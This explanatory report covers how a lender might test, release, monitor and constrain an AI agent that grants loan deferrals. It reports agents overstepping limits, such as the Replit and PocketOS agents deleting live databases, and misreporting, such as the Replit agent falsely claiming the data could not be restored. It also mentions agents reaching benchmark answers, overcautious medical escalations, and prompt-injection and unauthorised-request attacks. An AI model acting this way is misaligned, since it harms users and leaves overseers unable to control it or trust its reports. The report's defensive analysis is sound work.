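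Most models performed well despite faulty tools and changed formats, but rewording affected some of them badly. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, robustness to rewording ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. The good results on faults may partly reflect a gentle test, because the test software in the study's published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, leaving only about 2% of calls with a lasting failure. The lender can't assume from these results that an agent will work reliably when the ledger is down for an hour.

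The Princeton group found that each GAIA question was stored in the same file as its answer, in a directory the agent could open, and that agents often visited websites with copies of the benchmark. The group blocked both routes to the answers before publishing its final results. It also corrected its formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed. Consistency figures from the early version of the study are therefore too low.

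The study used one software framework for each benchmark, and other frameworks could give different results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. GPT-4o's safety judgements can also be wrong.

### Later models

There is little evidence on models released since mid-2026. Princeton had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it published its final results, and the newest model in its study dates from May.

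Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model completes on all five runs, for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 came first with only 52%. Other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, and most of the rest were in the teens or lower. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Its tasks are also private.

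A newer model can be less reliable than the one it replaces. In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on identical tasks with matched settings, in both single and repeated attempts. Toloka ran the two models at different times and cannot rule out a change in OpenAI's servers. It presents the result as evidence that rankings depend on test setup, rather than as a general verdict on the model.

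The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, whose provenance is unclear, lists accuracy scores of 78.8% to 79.9% for Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on a successor to τ-bench. These scores do not measure how often the models succeed on every attempt at a task. The original benchmark's history also makes it hard to tell whether the remaining fifth reflects the models' mistakes or flaws in the test.

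### Which cases will fail?

A lender that cannot review every request wants to review those its agent is likely to get wrong. This depends more on discrimination, meaning whether the agent reports lower confidence on the requests it gets wrong, than on calibration. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help the lender choose which requests to review because they are all the same.

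Suppose the lender receives 1,000 requests, the agent decides 100 of them wrongly, and staff can review the 100 in which it is least confident. With a discrimination of 0.5, the reviewers would see about 10 of the errors, the same as if they had picked cases at random. With perfect discrimination, they would see all 100. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong decisions, GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 means they would see about 28 and miss the other 72. A poorly calibrated agent can still be useful here, because the lender only needs it to rank requests by confidence.

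Calibration has improved more than discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which questions they will get wrong, and some of the newest models are worse at this second task than their predecessors. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.52, barely better than chance.

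The study asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Other methods include training a separate model to predict failures or examining the model's internal probabilities. The study used self-rating because most customers of commercial models cannot see those probabilities and lack the labelled data to train a predictor. If the lender kept a record of past decisions and their outcomes, it would have such data and might do better than these scores suggest.

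### How much testing does a low failure rate need?

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, at a given level of confidence. If a system's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, that chance is just under 5%. A lender that tests 3,000 representative requests and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At 1,000 requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost one wrong outcome a day.

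As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free runs needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit is three divided by that limit. A limit of 1% takes about 300 runs, and a limit of 0.001% takes about 300,000. If one run fails, the lender would need about 4,700 runs to support the 0.1% claim, instead of about 3,000. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on τ-bench's 26 verified tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

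Running those 26 tasks 100 times each would show how consistently the agent handles them, but not how it handles a request unlike any of them. The runs have to be different cases, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones. Even then, a good overall result can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 2% of borrowers write in a language other than English, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of them. If the agent handled all 60 correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be almost 5%.

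Someone also has to determine the right answer for each test case. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. The lender could reuse those answers when the provider changes the model, but would have to rerun the test.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how performance falls as tasks become longer. It records how long skilled people take on each task, usually in software, and tests models on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This time describes the difficulty of the task, so the model may finish much faster.

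Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025. A lender could not use an agent that fails half the time, so these horizons don't show that an agent is reliable enough to handle a deferral, even though it takes a clerk only 15 minutes.

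At higher success rates the horizon is much shorter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for a success rate p:

time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over an hour, about 14 times shorter. If the same ratio held for the best models in November, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about two hours.

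On this curve, nearly doubling the 50% horizon barely changes the success rate on short tasks. With the slope implied by those February estimates, a 15-minute task has a success rate of about 90% when the horizon is 14.5 hours and about 92% when it is 27 hours. These figures are only illustrative, because the curve comes from software tasks and may fit very short ones badly. An agent built for deferrals could do much better or worse.

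METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. That is a reason to expect the 99% horizon to be growing too, but from a much lower starting point that nobody has measured well.

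Even the 50% figures are uncertain, although their rate of growth is better established. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March. One reason for the uncertainty is that people have rarely completed the longest tasks under test conditions. When METR updated its method in January (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

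Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and on work that graders judge as a whole rather than with automatic tests. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Checking whether a loan is a year old resembles METR's software tasks because it has a definite answer, while deciding whether a borrower's difficulties are temporary calls for more judgement.

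*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style numbers from a different capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a gap that large is a good reason for the lender to test an agent on its own requests before relying on a public benchmark.

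### Will better models make these measures redundant?

The arithmetic partly supports the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Even if an agent's errors are completely random, its outcome consistency is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.996 at 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that two models with the same accuracy can still differ in important ways. They imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one sometimes misfiles documents while the other sometimes permanently deletes them. This reply holds up well even at very high accuracy, because a rare failure can still be severe. It is less convincing for consistency, which becomes almost redundant as accuracy approaches 100%.

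In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability remains a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work until an agent's accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there, though they acknowledge that they could be wrong. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of the study's trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The study cannot test this expectation because none of its models came close to 99% accuracy on either benchmark.

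Even if an agent reached 99.999%, it might be impossible to show this. The lender would need about 300,000 test cases without a failure, which is as many requests as it receives in 300 working days. By then, the provider might well have replaced the model.

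## What must be shown before release, and again after every change?

A lender cannot practically run enough test cases before launch to prove a very low failure rate, so some of the evidance has to come from real use. A staged release limits the harm while that evidence is collected. The agent starts with no power to affect anyone and gains cases and authority only as its results justify them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, argues that decisions to give an agent more authority should depend on how it has used the authority it already has, rather than on how capable its model is.

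### From a written task to wider use

The first step is a written statement of the task. It supplements the operating policy with a list of the cases the agent must hand over and the name of the person who can stop the agent. Without this statement, nobody can say which test results are failures. The lender can check it by having two employees apply it to the same past requests and seeing whether they reach the same outcomes.

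The second stage is a test on past cases. The lender's old decisions are a poor answer key because they contain its mistakes. If Wells Fargo had tested an agent against its own loan-modification decisions, an agent that calculated attorneys' fees correctly would have scored worse than one that repeated the bank's error. Staff therefore have to decide the test cases afresh.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent processes live requests but cannot change the ledger or send letters. Employees decide the same requests without seeing its answers. This tests the agent on current borrowers' requests, but not on the consequences of its own actions, such as a borrower's angry reply to its letter.

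The agent then handles a small share of real cases, in what engineers call a canary release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that this may be enough for an agent that only summarises, while one that changes records may need a person to approve each action. It also calls for a stop condition, a named authority to stop the release, and a ban on the agent changing itself during the trial. The lender should pick the cases at random, since good results on short, simple files are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the rest.

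The thresholds below are illustrative. They assume that the lender will accept an error rate below 1%.

| Stage | Cases | Evidence that permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 50 past requests, two employees | Same outcome on at least 48 | Disagreements that reveal a gap in the statement |
| Past cases | 3,000 requests, decided afresh | At most 20 wrong | A 21st error, or any forbidden action |
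| Shadow mode | 20,000 requests over 20 working days | Disagrees with staff no more often than two employees disagree with each other | More disagreement than that, or any attempt at a forbidden action |
| Release with approval | 1,000 requests, 50 a day | At most 4 wrong before correction | A fifth error, or any forbidden action |
| Release without approval | 3,000 requests, 100 a day, all checked the next day | At most 20 wrong | Five errors in a day, or any forbidden action |
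| Wider use | All requests, 50 a day checked at random | Continued use while errors stay below 1% | A material change, or a rise in errors |

To support a true error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, an agent can make at most 20 errors in 3,000 cases or at most four in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1%, five errors in a day among 100 requests would occur by chance about once in 270 days. The approval stage uses the 1,000-case sample, so an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass it only 44% of the time. The lender could give good agents a better chance of passing by running that stage for longer, but the three live stages already take 70 working days, or 14 weeks.

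### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah grants companies temporary relief from state rules so that they can test AI products. The Utah Department of Commerce set minimum rates of physician agreement for Legion, whose system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and their agreement with the system must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. The company then moves to monthly random samples.

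The first gate permits four disagreements in 250 cases, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The second gate gives much stronger evidence, but by then patients can receive the drugs before a physician looks at the case.

Another company, Doctronic, has taken longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every case. They agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals, but the second review could only raise the approval rate because it covered only disagreements. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians,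 though the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the 91% figure would apply to a version no longer in use.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefits. When the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every refill. Under the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish the results that triggered each new phase and to compare AI–human disagreement with disagreement between humans. Without that comparison, the 91% figure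 is hard to interpret. The programme is growing nonetheless. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) describes three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review.

### How teams release agents in practice

Few teams seem to follow such a formal process. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the interviewed teams, 75% had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, the most common method, and 52% used a model as a judge.

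Benchmarks were scarce partly because experts needed months to label the data. Feedback could also be slow. One team with an AI insurance agent learned of errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

The teams compensated by restraining their agents. In the survey, 68% of 60 systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looked up coverage, reviewed medical necessity and identified risks, in that order. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent diagnosing an outage could write a report, for example, but an engineer made the repair. Three teams used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. Another gave its agent the user's permissions, but found that agents could get around them when tools and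 documents had conflicting settings.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and at events for agent developers, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and respondents could skip any question. The researchers warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main analysis covers only agents that reached pilot or production. Teams that failed may have used the same restraints, so the analysis cannot show that the restraints made agents succeed. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so some teams may have relaxed their step limits.

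### How much evidence does a use need?

An agent that searches documents does not need 14 weeks of trials. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to match the evidence to the risk in drug development. The team, which includes staff of AstraZeneca, Nvidia and the research company IQVIA, drew on 113 sources and 18 expert interviews. VITAL has four layers: define the use and its risk, establish basic controls, test the agent's behaviour including its intermediate steps, and document the results. The risk score is

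R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

The value of A ranges from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for a system that changes its own behaviour over time. The first two multipliers range from 1 to 1.5, and patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. A score from 10 up to 20 is "high" and one from 20 up to 35 is "very high". Some uses have a minimum category whatever their score. For example, a use that affects patients' eligibility is always at least "high".

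An organisation scores the risk before considering its controls, so it cannot lower the score by promising human review. The score also reflects what the agent could access with its credentials if a control failed, not only what its instructions permit.

Burugupalli and colleagues allow other industries to replace patient impact with a different consequence, provided they recalibrate the scale. With the original numbers, the deferral agent might get 7 for carrying out bounded actions, 1.25 each for reversibility and transparency, and 1.5 for affecting eligibility. These would multiply to a score of 16.4, which is rated high. The paper's system that only advises on trial design scores 30.4, because it balances competing goals and its advice is hard to explain and to undo. Oddly, this adviser scores almost twice as high as an agent that acts alone, and a lender might reasonably give autonomy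 more weight.

VITAL's numbers are admittedly illustrative. When the researchers compressed the multipliers, three of their four example uses moved down a category. VITAL is therefore more useful as a list of what to examine than as a measuring instrument. A planned 12-to-18-month prospective evaluation will test whether independent assessors assign the same categories and whether the method catches known failures.

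### Where long tasks go wrong

VITAL's emphasis on intermediate steps has some empirical support. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In a 20-step deferral, that would be around step four, when the agent is still reading the file.

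In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

This limits the value of checkpoints, which save an agent's state so that it can restart from there. Restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting 43%. For the lender, this favours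 a check straight after the agent reads the file, by a judge that sees the original documents instead of the agent's summary.

Some failures came from the software around the model. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, a provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The lender should test what its own system sends to a borrower when the model stops halfway.

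Claude did the annotation, and the study reports no check of agreement between human annotators. The study estimated which controls would have helped without rerunning the agents with them. It covers only failures, so it does not show how often successful runs contain ignored warnings. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about errors that move money.

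### Fixed workflows or improvised plans?

An agent can plan each request from scratch or follow a sequence of steps that engineers have already tested. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) argues that improvised plans are in effect untested prototypes. It proposes a shared store of workflows that have each gone through design, testing, simulated attacks and staged release, so that many users share the cost of that work.

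Their example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An improvising agent searches the inbox, where it may choose the wrong Bob or obey instructions hidden in a malicious message. An engineered alternative adds a booking button to emails that recommend a place listed on a trusted site, and the user clicks the right one. If an attacker fools the model that classifies emails, the button appears on the wrong email.

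Relying on prebuilt workflows makes the agent less flexible. When no workflow fits a request, the agent can refuse, make the user wait while a new one is built, or improvise in the meantime with no extra protection. It can also chain several workflows together, but that combination may be untested. The proposal includes no experiment and depends on two unproven hypotheses: that AI can do most of the engineering, and that people's requests are similar enough for workflows to be reused.

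The second hypothesis is safe for the lender, which handles the same kind of request 250,000 times a year. If building and testing a workflow took 500 hours, that would be about seven seconds per request in the first year. The model could read the file and draft the letter, while ordinary code applied the eligibility rules, wrote to the ledger and withheld the letter until the ledger entry succeeded. An employee would have to handle a message that asks for a deferral, a new payment date and a late-fee refund all at once, which is reasonable when the decision affects someone's home.

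### When something changes

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues found that instructions and surrounding software become fitted to one model's behavior, so a newer model can break a working agent. One software-development team had to keep old models running alongside new ones. Teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade.

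In a small manual test of Claude models reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, which could stop the next program from reading it. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the provider was the cause, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

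*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) provides stronger but still limited evidence of silent changes. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs of GPT-4o in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same dated model name. The researchers infer an unannounced update. The zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, although the researchers checked that the protocol and model name matched. The lender could guard against both by rerunning 100 stored requests every night.

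*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a release baseline that can include instructions, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as the model. Any of these can change, so the lender should give the whole combination one version number. Otherwise it might raise the deferral limit to six months in the policy but leave it at three in the agent's instructions, or restore an old model but keep the instructions written for the new one.

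To compare versions, the lender can use a measure from *RADE* (2026), the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the outcome a version chooses for request x. Suppose both versions are wrong on 30 of the 3,000 stored cases. Their accuracy is identical, but the new version may have corrected all 30 old errors and made 30 others, in which case D is 2%. However, an agent that errs at random on 1% of cases would also show a D of about 2% if the lender ran the same version twice, so the lender needs to measure that background level first. It also has to rerun every stored case, because no universal signal identifies the cases that an update will break, according to the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

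*Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent when its provider releases a new model version and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. If a clerk needs 15 minutes for each deferral, the lender would immediately have to find more than 30 full-time employees. Keeping the approved version in use while testing its successor is more practical, as long as the provider still offers the older version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Fourteen weeks of trials would use up more than a quarter of a 12-month life.

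Smaller changes need a shorter release process, but a new tool or a higher limit gives the agent new authority and should go through every stage. Even a new sentence in the instructions justifies rerunning the stored cases, because *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-meant additions could damage performance on particular tasks. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes software that uses such test results to decide whether to promote, hold or roll back a release. For changes to instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends trying the new version on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the lender that is at most 200 requests, and even if the trial found no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.5%. A borrower might also take weeks to contest a wrongful refusal, by which time the trial would be over.

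### Monitoring a live system

An agent's results can worsen even when nobody has changed the agent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. A flood that brings in hundreds of borrowers with damaged homes causes data drift. An investor causes concept drift by tightening its deferral guidelines, because some approvals that were correct under the old guidelines would now be wrong.

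Some drift is easy to detect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring the mix of tools an agent calls and repeating the tests when that mix changes. The lender could monitor refusals in the same way. If it normally refuses 200 of 1,000 requests a day, chance alone would produce 240 or more refusals on only about one day in 1,000.

That alarm would not go off if wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals rose together. Reviewers would detect this only by checking individual cases. Telling a 2% error rate from 1% takes roughly 800 checked cases, or 16 working days at 50 a day. By then, about 160 more borrowers would have received a wrong outcome. Checking more cases each day would shorten the delay.

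When monitoring finds a material change, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning the agent to shadow mode until it requalifies for the authority it had. Restoring an earlier version prevents further errors of the new kind, but it does not correct ledger entries already made or withdraw letters already sent. The lender also has to find every request the faulty version decided and correct the wrong decisions.

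## How can rules be enforced when the system acts?

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's account describes a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The German technology site heise reports that the project's instruction file also required explicit permission for any change.

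The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the restore function had worked. heise reports that he still lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time spent on the app before the deletion, so the lasting loss may have been smaller.

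The warnings made a deletion less likely, but the agent could still delete live data because it had write access to the single database Replit used for both testing and live data. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit's documentation now describes separate development and production databases. The agent can change the development database but can only read the production one, through a read-only copy. The live data would therefore survive even if the agent misunderstood an instruction as badly as before. Publishing the app applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

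That fix enforced one rule, but the code freeze remained only a request. After the changes, SaaStr wrote that enforcing a freeze was still a problem, and that even a planned mode for discussing work without changing code did not seem to solve it.

The lender cannot copy Replit's solution, because the lender's agent has to change the live ledger to do its job. The lender instead needs an enforcement point, which lets some changes through and stops others.

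### One deferral, step by step

Suppose the agent has read a borrower's file and decided to postpone two payments. Because it has no direct access to the ledger, it sends the enforcement point a structured proposal to grant a two-month deferral on loan 4817, covering $2,400.

The enforcement point identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. The agent has its own credentials, and the proposal includes a reference to the borrower's signed-in session. The enforcement point confirms that loan 4817 belongs to that borrower. The deferral agent works on every loan the lender services, so without this check it could act on a loan the borrower has no rights over. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as an intermediary using its authority on behalf of someone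 who lacks it.

Next, the enforcement point looks up the version of the operating policy now in force and the facts that the policy refers to. It then allows the proposal and passes it to the ledger, blocks it and gives the agent a reason, or holds it until an employee decides. In each case it records the proposal, the two identities, the policy version and the result.

Surapani and colleagues argue for making this decision at every action, instead of once when the agent starts work. An agent that was entitled to open a file might not be entitled to change the ledger five minutes later.

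### A policy as code

An enforcement point can apply a rule only if the rule refers to things it can look up. A short policy for deferrals might read:

```
Deferral policy, version 7
Action: grant a deferral

1. BLOCK if months > 3
2. BLOCK if loan age < 12 months
3. HOLD  if the loan has had an earlier deferral
4. HOLD  if amount > $5,000
5. ALLOW otherwise
```

The enforcement point works down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Three proposals would have these results:

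| Proposal | Months | Loan age | Earlier deferrals | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 months | 0 | $2,400 | Allow, rule 5 |
| B | 6 | 48 months | 0 | $7,200 | Block, rule 1 |
| C | 3 | 26 months | 1 | $3,600 | Hold, rule 3 |

The order of the rules matters because Proposal B also meets the conditions of rule 4. If rule 4 came first, an employee in a hurry could approve a six-month deferral that the lender never permits. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, also puts its strictest limits ahead of ordinary rules so that a broad permission cannot override them.

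The agent's proposal supplies the number of months and the amount, but the enforcement point reads the loan's age and history from the ledger. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows the benefit of checking records this way. In one of its simulated airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs when a fixed check read the booking record, but in at most one of 16 without that check.

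The lender must also decide what the system should do if the ledger is down and it can't check the loan's age. Reddy and colleagues let an action through when a check crashed, to avoid adding wrongful blocks to their experiment. The lender should hold the deferral instead, because it can usually wait an hour.

Version 7 does not cover refusals. Another rule could hold any refusal where the ledger shows the borrower meets every recorded condition. That would catch some wrongful refusals that a cap on months or money misses, but not one that depended on whether the borrower's hardship was temporary.

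### Limiting what the agent can reach

A policy has fewer actions to block if the agent has little access. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The deferral agent needs to read borrowers' files and propose deferrals, but not to delete loans or change bank details. The enforcement point can keep the credentials for writing to the ledger.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a startup. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* relays the founder's explanation: access tokens had broad permissions, the hosting company's interface let a single call erase the storage without confirmation, and the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database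 in 9 seconds"* adds that the company had not realised what the token allowed, and that it eventually recovered the data. The article also warns that some details come from the chatbot's account of itself. The founder's main point does not depend on that account, because a token that worked only in the test environment could not have erased live data, whatever the agent tried to do.

The agent also needs its own identity. If it used an employee's login, the ledger would record its entries as the employee's, and the lender couldn't block the agent without locking out the employee too. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

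Permissions should expire as well. If the deferral agent has access to one borrower's file for only ten minutes, a mistake it makes an hour later cannot affect that file. Permanent access to all files is simpler to run, because slow requests don't lose access partway through, but an error can then affect any borrower's file at any time.

### Grants with exact details

Some actions need a person's approval, which protects more when it specifies exactly what the person approved. Suppose an employee approves an agent's request to refund $60 in late fees, but the agent then misplaces a decimal point and proposes $600. If the system recorded only "refund approved", the larger payment goes through. If the approval states the loan, the receiving account, the amount and an expiry time, the enforcement point blocks the payment because the amount doesn't match.

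The same method works for documents. In Zhao's example email policy, a grant names the recipient and contains a digital fingerprint of the attachment. If the agent changes the attachment after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches. A grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count. Zhao also suggests that the mail gateway check the grant before delivery, so that it can prevent a breach instead of only leaving evidence of one.

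One approval can cover several actions and still specify each one exactly. Under Zhao's example policy, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, so a person approves the batch once. An employee at the lender could approve 40 listed refunds in the same way, but any further refund would need its own grant.

Limits on individual actions do not limit the total. The agent could keep each deferral below $5,000 and still defer every loan in the portfolio. If the lender normally grants about 800 deferrals a day, it could have the enforcement point hold any after the 900th. Chance alone would almost never produce that many, so reaching the limit would be a good reason to look for a fault. For a single task, *TraceGrant* (2026) ties each action to an obligation the agent still has to fulfil, evidence for the action's important details, and what remains of a fixed budget. After the agent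 pays a refund, it no longer has the authority to pay that refund again.

Actions that are acceptable alone can also be dangerous in combination. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares each action with earlier ones in the same task, so it can deny network access to an agent that has just read sensitive data, for example. Rules about combinations are harder to design than a cap because the lender has to foresee which combinations are dangerous. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the field's main unsolved problems.

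### The design and tests of aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one gateway. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot read or change the policy.

Users sign each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a random number that works only once. By default, the gateway rejects a message if its time differs from the current time by more than 300 seconds. The agent must attach the identifier of the user's latest verified message to every action it proposes. If the agent reads an email saying that the owner has approved a payment, the email does not authorize the payment because the owner has not signed it.

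The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether details such as the recipient or web address are within limits, and whether too many such actions have already taken place. It also stores the passwords for other systems and supplies them only after allowing an action. Kodathala stresses that the gateway protects only the tools routed through it, so whoever deploys it has to disable any other tools that do the same job.

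Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios in which someone without authority tried to get the agent to act. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single attempt at the forbidden action counted as a failure. The 14 models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the scenarios, and the most expensive model refused half. No forbidden action reached a tool when the gateway was in place.

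As Kodathala acknowledges, a policy that forbids an action can be expected to stop it. More usefully, the result no longer depended on the model, so a lender could switch providers without having to retest how well each new model resists such requests.

A second comparison shows more clearly the effect of checking who requested an action. On nine cases based on documented agent failures, the full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the details of actions but not who had requested them blocked four. In the other five, the person asking was not entitled to use the tools, although the owner was. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the results compare the value of the components and do not rank rival products.

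### What the checks cost and achieve

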